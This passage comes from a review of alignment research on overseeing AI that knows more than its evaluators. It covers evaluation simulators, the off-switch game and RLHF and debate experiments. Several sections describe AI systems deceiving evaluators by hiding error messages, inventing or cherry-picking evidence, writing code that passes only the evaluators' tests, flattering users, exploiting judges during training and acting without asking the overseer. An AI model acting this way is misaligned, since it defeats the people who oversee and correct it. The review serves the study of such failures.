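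The running example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question about the weather and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but not an answer about sunshine, because the station doesn't measure sunshine. The AI may be able to infer sunshine from its effect on the measurements, but the developers' feedback cannot depend directly on sunshine.

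Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model. The two can differ. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a wrong call in good faith. So will a referee who wrongly suspects that reliable linesmen have taken bribes. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding truthful answers therefore looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

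The difficulty is what the agent does outside training. Let S be the set of circumstances that training covers, such as weather stations in cool countries. An agent is robustly capable on S if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them. Let Y be the true answer to a question, E the evaluator's best guess, and D the agent's answer. The theorem has four conditions:

- The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.
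- The evaluator makes no mistakes anywhere in S.
- The evaluator makes a mistake in at least one circumstance outside S.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, so it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that answers E everywhere rather than an honest agent. This agent is the same as the human simulator, but Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator because the evaluator could be another program.

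The proof generalises the SmartVault argument. Within S, the goals of giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer favour the same behaviour, so an indifferent method may return an agent with either goal.

In the weather reporter example, suppose the evaluator judges sunshine from temperature and rainfall alone, and counts every warm, dry day as sunny. This rule is always correct at the training stations, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator both answer all 1,000 questions correctly. Then a report from a desert gives 38 degrees, no rain and a strong wind. The agent's model implies that the wind has raised enough dust to hide the sun, and gives sunshine a probability of 10%. The honest agent answers that the sun isn't shining, but the simulator answers that it is, because the evaluator would think so.

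A related theorem applies when evaluators make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm. If an evaluator misjudges 10% of days at random, a true answer still gets an average reward of 0.9, and a false one gets 0.1. But if the evaluator misjudges every hot, windy day, the false answer gets a reward of 1 on those days and the true answer gets 0.

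Economists know how to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this requires the auctioneer to hand over the object every time, and the bidders' goals are fixed in advance. Developers want an AI that answers honestly after training, when nobody rewards honesty, so training has to give it the right goal.

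The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that developers can't be certain of avoiding a simulator, but doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. The result depends mostly on the condition of indifference, which real training methods don't meet. They tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and Christiano and colleagues considered using this tendency by penalising complexity and computing time. The theorem doesn't show that such attempts must fail. It also covers only methods that depend on the agent's behaviour. Two agents that give identical answers may compute them differently, so developers who could read a model's internals might be able to reward the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for experiments.

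They also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world it describes, and that every variable has a name that both sides use. In one of their examples, which amounts to an observation gap, Neptune was latent for astronomers, who had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In another, an inference gap, a drone sends its laser measurements to a person who can see the points but cannot work out the objects' shapes. They deliberately leave out concept gaps, so even if ontology identification were completely solved, perfect feedback in training would not guarantee an honest agent. Without shared variables, it may not even be clear what honesty requires. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

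### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers who cannot prevent an evaluator's mistakes might still be able to account for them. If they know what the evaluator thought was happening, they can treat the feedback as a judgement of that rather than of what actually happened.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an agent installing software can hide the error messages, which leaves the evaluator with an empty log. The paper represents the evaluator's belief as a probability for each sequence of events that could have produced the log.

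A simplified version shows how the evaluator's belief affects the agent's incentives. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and the evaluator believes that an empty log hides a failure with probability *p*. An empty log then earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* and a visible failure earns −1, so an agent that has failed gains by hiding the errors unless *p* is 1. An agent that has succeeded without leaving a record also earns 1 − 2*p*, but would earn 1 if it printed proof. With *p* = 0.1, it gains from printing the proof as long as any resulting loss is less than 0.2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls hiding the errors deceptive inflation and producing the proof overjustification.

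Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, thought it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. They assume instead that people think in features, such as whether a program is simple or a story is scary. Let ξ be everything that happens in one episode and *o* what the evaluator observes of it. The evaluator's ontology, λ, gives the true strength of each feature, λ(ξ). Another function, ε, gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are present, ε(*o*). A list of numbers, R, records how much the evaluator likes each feature. Then

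true value of the episode = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

feedback = ⟨ε(*o*), R⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developers know the feedback and want the true value.

They mention an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had done so when the hand was only in front of the ball. The theory can describe this case with two features, "grasped" and "looks grasped". An evaluator watching from the front believes that both are present, so ε(*o*) = (1, 1), and gives feedback of 10. From this, the developers can infer only that the two entries of R add up to 10. An evaluator who cares about grasping has R = (10, 0), but R = (0, 10) fits the feedback equally well, and an AI trained on it would learn to hold its hand between the camera and the ball.

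A side view can resolve the ambiguity. The evaluator sees that the hand is not touching the ball but would appear to be from the front, so ε(*o*) = (0, 1), and gives feedback of 0. The second entry of R must therefore be 0, which makes the first 10. The developers can now correct the original judgement: if the hand was only in front of the ball, then λ(ξ) = (0, 1) and the episode was worth 0, even though the evaluator gave it 10.

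Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undecided. After feedback on the front view alone, R could be (10 − *t*, *t*) for any number *t*. In general, two lists of preferences are indistinguishable if their difference would earn zero feedback on every observation. The ambiguity is the set of disagreements about true value that such differences produce. If there are no such disagreements, the model of the evaluator is complete.

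One theorem shows that completeness holds if the features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed in on some occasions. For instance, a hand that grasps the ball behind a screen has features (1, 0). That equals (1, 1) − (0, 1), so its value is 10 − 0 = 10, although nobody has judged such a case. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace an observation. Developers who already knew that the evaluator doesn't care about appearances would have needed only the front view.

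The test also shows that evaluators can overlook many individual problems but must recognise each kind of problem in at least one case. In another of the paper's examples, people evaluate programs and never notice a security flaw. The entry for flaws is then zero in every ε(*o*), so the feedback is compatible with any attitude to flaws, including a liking for them. Noticing a flaw in one program removes the ambiguity, even if the evaluators still miss the flaw in another program.

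At the chemical plant, this requirement is easier to meet than it first appears, because the engineers would recognise lung damage in a patient and their feedback on sick patients could establish that it is bad. But to judge tonight's settings, somebody has to supply λ(ξ), which includes the lung damage those settings will cause, and only the agent's model contains that information.

Nobody can write down a person's full list of features either, so Lang and Forré use a substitute model of the evaluator. One model covers another if it can reproduce all the true values and all the feedback that the other allows. They prove that a complete model that covers the evaluator's real model leads to the correct values, even though the real model is unknown.

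A linear ontology translation is enough for covering. Let λ̂(ξ) be the internal activity of a large AI model when it reads about an episode, and ε̂(*o*) its activity when it represents what a person would believe. The translation is a table of weights, Ψ, that converts both into the person's features:

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(*o*) = ε(*o*).

Suppose three of the AI's variables measure pressure on the left finger, pressure on the right finger and how far the hand overlaps the ball on screen. If "grasped" is half the first plus half the second, the preferences (10, 0) become (5, 5, 0) in the AI's variables. The developers would fit a list of preferences to the feedback directly in the AI's variables, without having to discover this table, and completeness would ensure that the values were right. This is an advantage over Christiano's bridging hypotheses, which require the overseer to work out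 what the variables mean.

The translation must be linear, however. If a grasp needs pressure from both fingers, no weighted sum of the two finger variables can represent it, because a sum that gives 0 for each finger alone also gives 0 for both together. The AI would need another variable that is active only when both fingers press. Large models may well contain such variables, but the theorem assumes that a suitable translation exists and gives no reason to expect one.

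The second equation is harder to satisfy because it requires the AI model to represent the evaluator's misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. When the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, developers could give the AI the same limited view. Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal. In effect, developers would deliberately build a human simulator to correct for human mistakes instead of training the AI to repeat them.

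Errors in this simulation would carry over to the values. Suppose the evaluator watching from the side still thought there was some grip, so that ε(*o*) was really (0.2, 1), and gave feedback of 2. Developers who assumed (0, 1) would conclude that R = (8, 2) and reward the AI for appearances. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work. They also point out that one can always describe an evaluator with the single feature "goodness", but using that description requires already knowing how good each episode is. The method helps only if people's beliefs are easier to model than their values.

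### When a helpful agent does better by not asking

Learning the overseer's values would not be enough to make an agent defer if the overseer knew less than the agent. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI is unsure what a person wants and can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. The person knows their own preferences and everything the AI knows, so a helpful AI has no reason not to wait. This fits Christiano's argument that an agent that serves its overseer's preferences will let the overseer turn it off.

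*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. The state of the world, S, is hidden, but the human receives an observation O_H and the AI an observation O_A. The AI then acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the human chooses whether to allow the action. Both players receive the same payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and waiting does not itself reduce the payoff.

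In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The AI has obtained a piece of code that works on one version, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is:

| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
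|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they allow it. Since each version is equally likely, the expected payoff is 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, with payoffs of +3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, with a payoff of +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, the highest the two can achieve. Because the AI shares the human's goals completely, it follows this policy, and so it sometimes acts before the human can stop it.

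Garber and colleagues then proved a condition under which this cannot happen. If O_A is independent of S once O_H is known, so that the AI's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is a best strategy in which the AI always waits, because the human can make any decision the AI could have made, with information at least as good. Conversely, an AI whose information includes everything relevant in the human's never needs to wait. The first case resembles the condition Christiano argued for in 2016, that the overseer's information must contain the agent's.

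If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is also one of its best strategies. In the file example, it only needs to report one word, "legacy" or "modern". The human can then run each kind of code on the right version, which raises the expected payoff to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The most useful part of this result for informed oversight is that a full explanation removes the AI's reason to bypass its overseer.

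Partial improvements in what the human knows or what the AI can communicate can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The AI always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but in the best strategy the AI now runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The extra information makes a better combination of decisions possible, but only if the AI acts alone in some cases. Letting the AI send one more message can also change its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting.

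These calculations assume the human knows the AI's strategy and draws conclusions from the AI's decision to ask. Real people may ignore that clue. Garber and colleagues found that giving more information to someone who ignores the clue can lower the payoff, so a helpful AI could have a reason to keep its overseer less informed.

The AI's independence serves the human if the payoff includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the human also values being asked, at *b* points each time. Always waiting is then worth 1 + *b*, and waiting only for modern code is worth 7/4 + *b*/2. Always waiting is better only when *b* exceeds 1.5, which is large compared with payoffs of 3 and 5. A designer who wants deference as protection against mistakes in the payoff therefore cannot rely on the payoff to produce it.

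The game lasts a single round, and Garber and colleagues assume that its rules are common knowledge. The human doesn't know which code the AI has, but does know what "legacy" means and how much each outcome is worth. Garber and colleagues don't know how often examples like theirs occur in practice.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth argued informally, in reply to Yudkowsky, that an AI that predicts people may need some of their concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one mind's concept must be a function of another's variables.

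They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains them with Λ_B. A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly. Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once someone knows the latent, X₁ gives them no further information about X₂. They ask when Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses.

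She can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it, and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions natural. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. One can measure it in any part of the container, and once it is known, the movements of molecules in one part give almost no information about those in another.

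When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. By redundancy, Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λ_A has a single value for each value of Λ_B. Λ_A is therefore a function of Λ_B.

The converse also has a short proof. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by being told X₁ again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂, so her latent must be redundant.

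The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions have small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of entropy, or remaining uncertainty. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, the uncertainty about Λ_A given Λ_B is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Mediation is exact because the flips are independent given the bias. By the theorem, then, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

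This is encouraging for the SmartVault. Let X₁ and X₂ be what two people see from opposite sides of the pedestal. Whether the diamond is there is a natural latent if either view alone settles it and it accounts for everything the two views have in common. Suppose the AI's variables also account for what the views have in common, and the AI and the people make the same predictions about those views. Then the people's concept must be a function of the AI's variables, even if those variables are neither natural nor recognisable, so a direct translator would exist.

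But the theorem helps least in the cases that matter most to an overseer. A photograph in front of the camera breaks redundancy, because the overseer can no longer tell from the camera's image whether the diamond is there. If X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras that a robber could fool together, the images reliably share only the appearance of a diamond, so "looks safe" may be a better natural latent than "is safe".

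A translation with a small average error can still have the same confusion. Suppose thefts happen on one night in 1,000. The uncertainty about whether tonight is one of them is only 0.011 bits, so a translation accurate to within 0.12 bits could ignore thefts completely. Its average accuracy over ordinary nights is also little evidence of how it would handle a plan that an AI found by searching for ways to get a high rating.

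The assumption of equal predictions is also hard to satisfy, since people want an AI's help largely because it predicts things they cannot. Alice and Bob don't have to agree about everything, so one could apply the theorem only to observations that people and the AI predict equally well. That may be enough for diamonds, but not for *q*, because only the agent's model predicts the lung disease.

Near-agreement between the two models is not safe either. Wentworth had raised this weakness in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. If Bob gives Alice's model a probability of about 2^−50 and otherwise relies on his own, fifty bits of evidence for her model, each of which doubles its odds, would bring his predictions close to hers. Fifty bits is little compared with the information in a long series of observations, yet a latent that is natural in one model may not be natural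 in the other. This is arguably how concepts should behave, since a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject. It is still a problem for an overseer, because the agent may have learned from such an experiment when the overseer has not.

Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. Natural latents don't always exist, and where they do, the theorem sets no limit on the resources needed for the search. Christiano's hoped-for budget of *kn* depends on how large those resources are.

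Their conditions seem plausible for stable objects that many observations reveal in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so the likely meanings must stand out before a baby hears the word. It is less clear that the conditions hold for a slow effect on health, which any single observation reveals only faintly. Grouping observations can help. Just as 500 rolls of a loaded die reveal its bias better than one roll, thousands of hospital records might determine a variable that no single patient's record could.

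### What the four results assume about shared concepts

The chemical plant example shows how different the assumptions are. In the setting of Friedl and colleagues, the engineers would already have *q* among their own variables. They could ask for its value and understand the reply, so their only worry would be whether it was honest. In the setting of Garber and colleagues, the engineers might not be able to observe *q*, but they would know how the payoff depends on it. The message "*q* is 0.83 tonight" would be as useful to them as "the code is legacy", so an agent that could send enough messages could always defer.

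Lang and Forré require less, because they let the agent have variables that the engineers lack, as long as some weighted sum of them matches "lung damage" and another part of the model represents what the engineers believe. Wentworth and Lorell derive a translation from shared predictions instead of assuming one at the start, but *q* matters because the agent and the engineers predict different things.

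This affects how far each result applies to a concept gap. The warning from Friedl and colleagues still holds, but the more hopeful results are less secure. Full communication restores deference only if the overseer understands the messages, and modelling an evaluator's beliefs recovers their values only if the AI's variables contain the evaluator's features in a usable form. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can justify that last condition for some everyday concepts, but not for a discovery that only the AI has made.

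## Studies of people and models overseeing work they cannot fully judge

Friedl and colleagues proved that training on an evaluator's judgements can produce a model that repeats the evaluator's mistakes, but they did not establish how often this happens. Researchers estimate this roughly in experiments by choosing questions whose answers they know, giving them to people or models who don't know the answers, and counting the mistakes.

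### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

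In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument. In the other task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Neither group was told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. RLHF barely improved the model's performance on either task, but it led evaluators to approve of the model's work more often and to misjudge it more often.

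| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. In programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs and were difficult to read.

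In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the model saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage, so it usually could not know the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When they corrected this for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model that could read whole passages, accuracy rose along with the reward. Wen replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles.

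Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a model that cannot find the right answer can only learn to persuade.

### Two advisers instead of one

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The idea is that exposing a lie should be easier than defending one against an informed opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

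*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate and describes them as mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text. This suggests that much of the early benefit came from closing an observation gap, since a debater could quote the passage that settled the question.

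More recent experiments have tested people who already hold an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, discussed each claim for three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then judged it again. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

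In the consultancy sessions, judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts earlier work with human consultants, which found that many errors of this kind arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out that evidence.

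Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants in the debate group chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

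The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from people becoming less sure of a mistaken belief. It finished about 8 points above guessing and 9 points above the consultancy group. A gap this size is useful if a developer can average many judgements, but it is too small to justify relying on any single one. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were 75% accurate, but they were only about a quarter of the total.

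People cannot judge every output in a large training run, so developers often use a weaker model as the judge. Results with model judges were worse. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that change was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also put several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them false beliefs and let them deliberate. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. The reverse happened on panels of different models.

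Comparing debate with consultancy may also make debate look better than it would in practice, because few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which a language model was right on three of the four questions they gave each person. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants could question the model for as long as they liked, and knew that it was usually right but not always.

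The participants scored 55% on their own and 71% with the model's help, but they would have scored 75% by always copying the model. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong, but lost more than this gain by rejecting correct answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer when they consulted it, so their scrutiny contributed little. In another 40, they drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

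Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The overall benefit was too small to be statistically reliable. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

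Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Much of their success may have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

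### Debate during training

In all of these experiments, researchers took models that had finished training and told them to debate. The informed oversight problem is about training itself, when a model has many thousands of attempts to discover what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during this kind of training.

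In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never learned the true answers and didn't improve during training.

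Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's performance held up for much longer with the critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

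This remedy differs from MONA's, which removes the reward for cheating over several steps but leaves the overseer to judge each step unaided. However, the critic can mislead the judge too. In early runs the judge favoured longer replies, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add some such restriction. A word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and Christiano had worried that a short hint might not be enough to convey the information an agent has.

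The experiment had no human judges, and the model acting as judge was only moderately weaker than the model it judged. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight success changes with the difference in ability between overseer and AI across four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed difference in ability, but that success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

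### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side learned to make arguments whose flaws nobody could find, so the honest side could not point them out. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. If it is prime, dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 1. The honest debater does the calculation and gets a different remainder, so they know 8,051 is not prime, even though they have not found a factor. The dishonest debater then claims that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but not which one.

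With a number this small, anyone can find 83 by searching. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller pieces, and the honest one can only guess which piece contains the error. In an argument of 1,024 steps with one false step, a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing the judge the flaw. Otherwise, the judge finds that the step being checked is true.

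If the judge distrusts any argument that one side calls flawed without saying where, a dishonest debater can discredit a valid argument by making the same complaint. When the valid argument is long and depends on every step, the honest debater can only answer that an error is unlikely, which is also what the dishonest debater said about the false argument.

Barnes and Christiano accept that an honest debater might escape in the case of prime numbers by explaining that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build a false argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one. The dishonest debater repeatedly asserts relevant claims that each have about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After ten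 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000, so the debater almost certainly has a false premise to build on and doesn't need to know which one it is.

The problem is closely related to the concept gap. An expert can be justifiably confident for reasons that take a few lines to explain in the expert's own concepts but thousands of steps in a layperson's. The expert may trust those concepts because of long experience, which is hard to break into steps at all. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can be impossibly long in a form people can judge. Translating an argument into human terms may therefore make it so long that even the AI cannot find its mistakes.

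*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks one claim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the claim in the last round. The prover's score rises by the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and falls by the same amount if it didn't.

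Suppose the prover's conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one is certainly false, so the conclusion is false. To win, the prover has to find a claim that deserves more than 90%. If it picks one at random and says the probability is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can no longer gain from it on average.

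Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always produce probabilities good enough to do this with not much more computation than the prover uses. The estimator repeatedly adjusts its estimates until the prover can find no pattern in the errors. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so the prover may offer only a few at a time.

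To be sure of winning, an honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of the studies show this has a ρ of 4. An argument in which a thousand steps must all hold has a ρ of 1,000.

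A larger ρ reduces the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels into which the argument divides. With three levels, a ρ of 4 guarantees a reward of 1/256, while a ρ of 1,000 guarantees one in a trillion, which is too small for any practical training process to detect. The method therefore rejects arguments that are true but unstable. This is safer than accepting false arguments, which the estimator can beat whether or not they are stable. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

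The theorem also assumes that people judge the final, simplest claims correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops that assumption for the case where a person questions a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these errors together let a false claim through 30% of the time, five independent checks would let it through only about 0.2% of the time. But an AI that has found a blind spot can exploit it in all five checks.

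### Describing a better evaluator

Another approach is to train with a flawed evaluator and tell the model that the evaluator is flawed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a description of the evaluator to every training example, so that the model can learn that different evaluators reward different behaviour. When the model is deployed, developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope that the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

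In their arithmetic experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Accepting one earned *s*, a measure of how easily the evaluator was swayed, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and was given in a label on each example. When *s* was 1.5, the model earned more by flattering the user than by telling the truth. In the test, the label gave an *s* of 0, a value the model had not seen before.

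The model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers with ordinary training but 21.6% with labels, which also raised its overall accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels made no difference, so the model was using the labels' meaning. The improvement is an average over nine runs. Six worked well, but in the other three the model kept flattering the user.

The second experiment trained a model on political articles written from strongly or moderately progressive or conservative viewpoints, then asked it to write articles for an "unbiased" evaluator. An automated grader found 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 82.0% for the original model.

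The method resembles the ELK prize proposal to extrapolate from increasingly careful overseers, and it may fail in the same way, by extrapolating only part of the way to the truth. One-digit addition can't reveal this failure, because the model already has the concept of a correct sum and training only has to get it to use that concept. Harris and colleagues present the experiments as a first demonstration. A harder test would need a fact that none of the evaluators in training could have recognised.

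### When there is too much to read

Outside the laboratory, AI systems produce more work than anyone can review, even when an expert could understand each piece.

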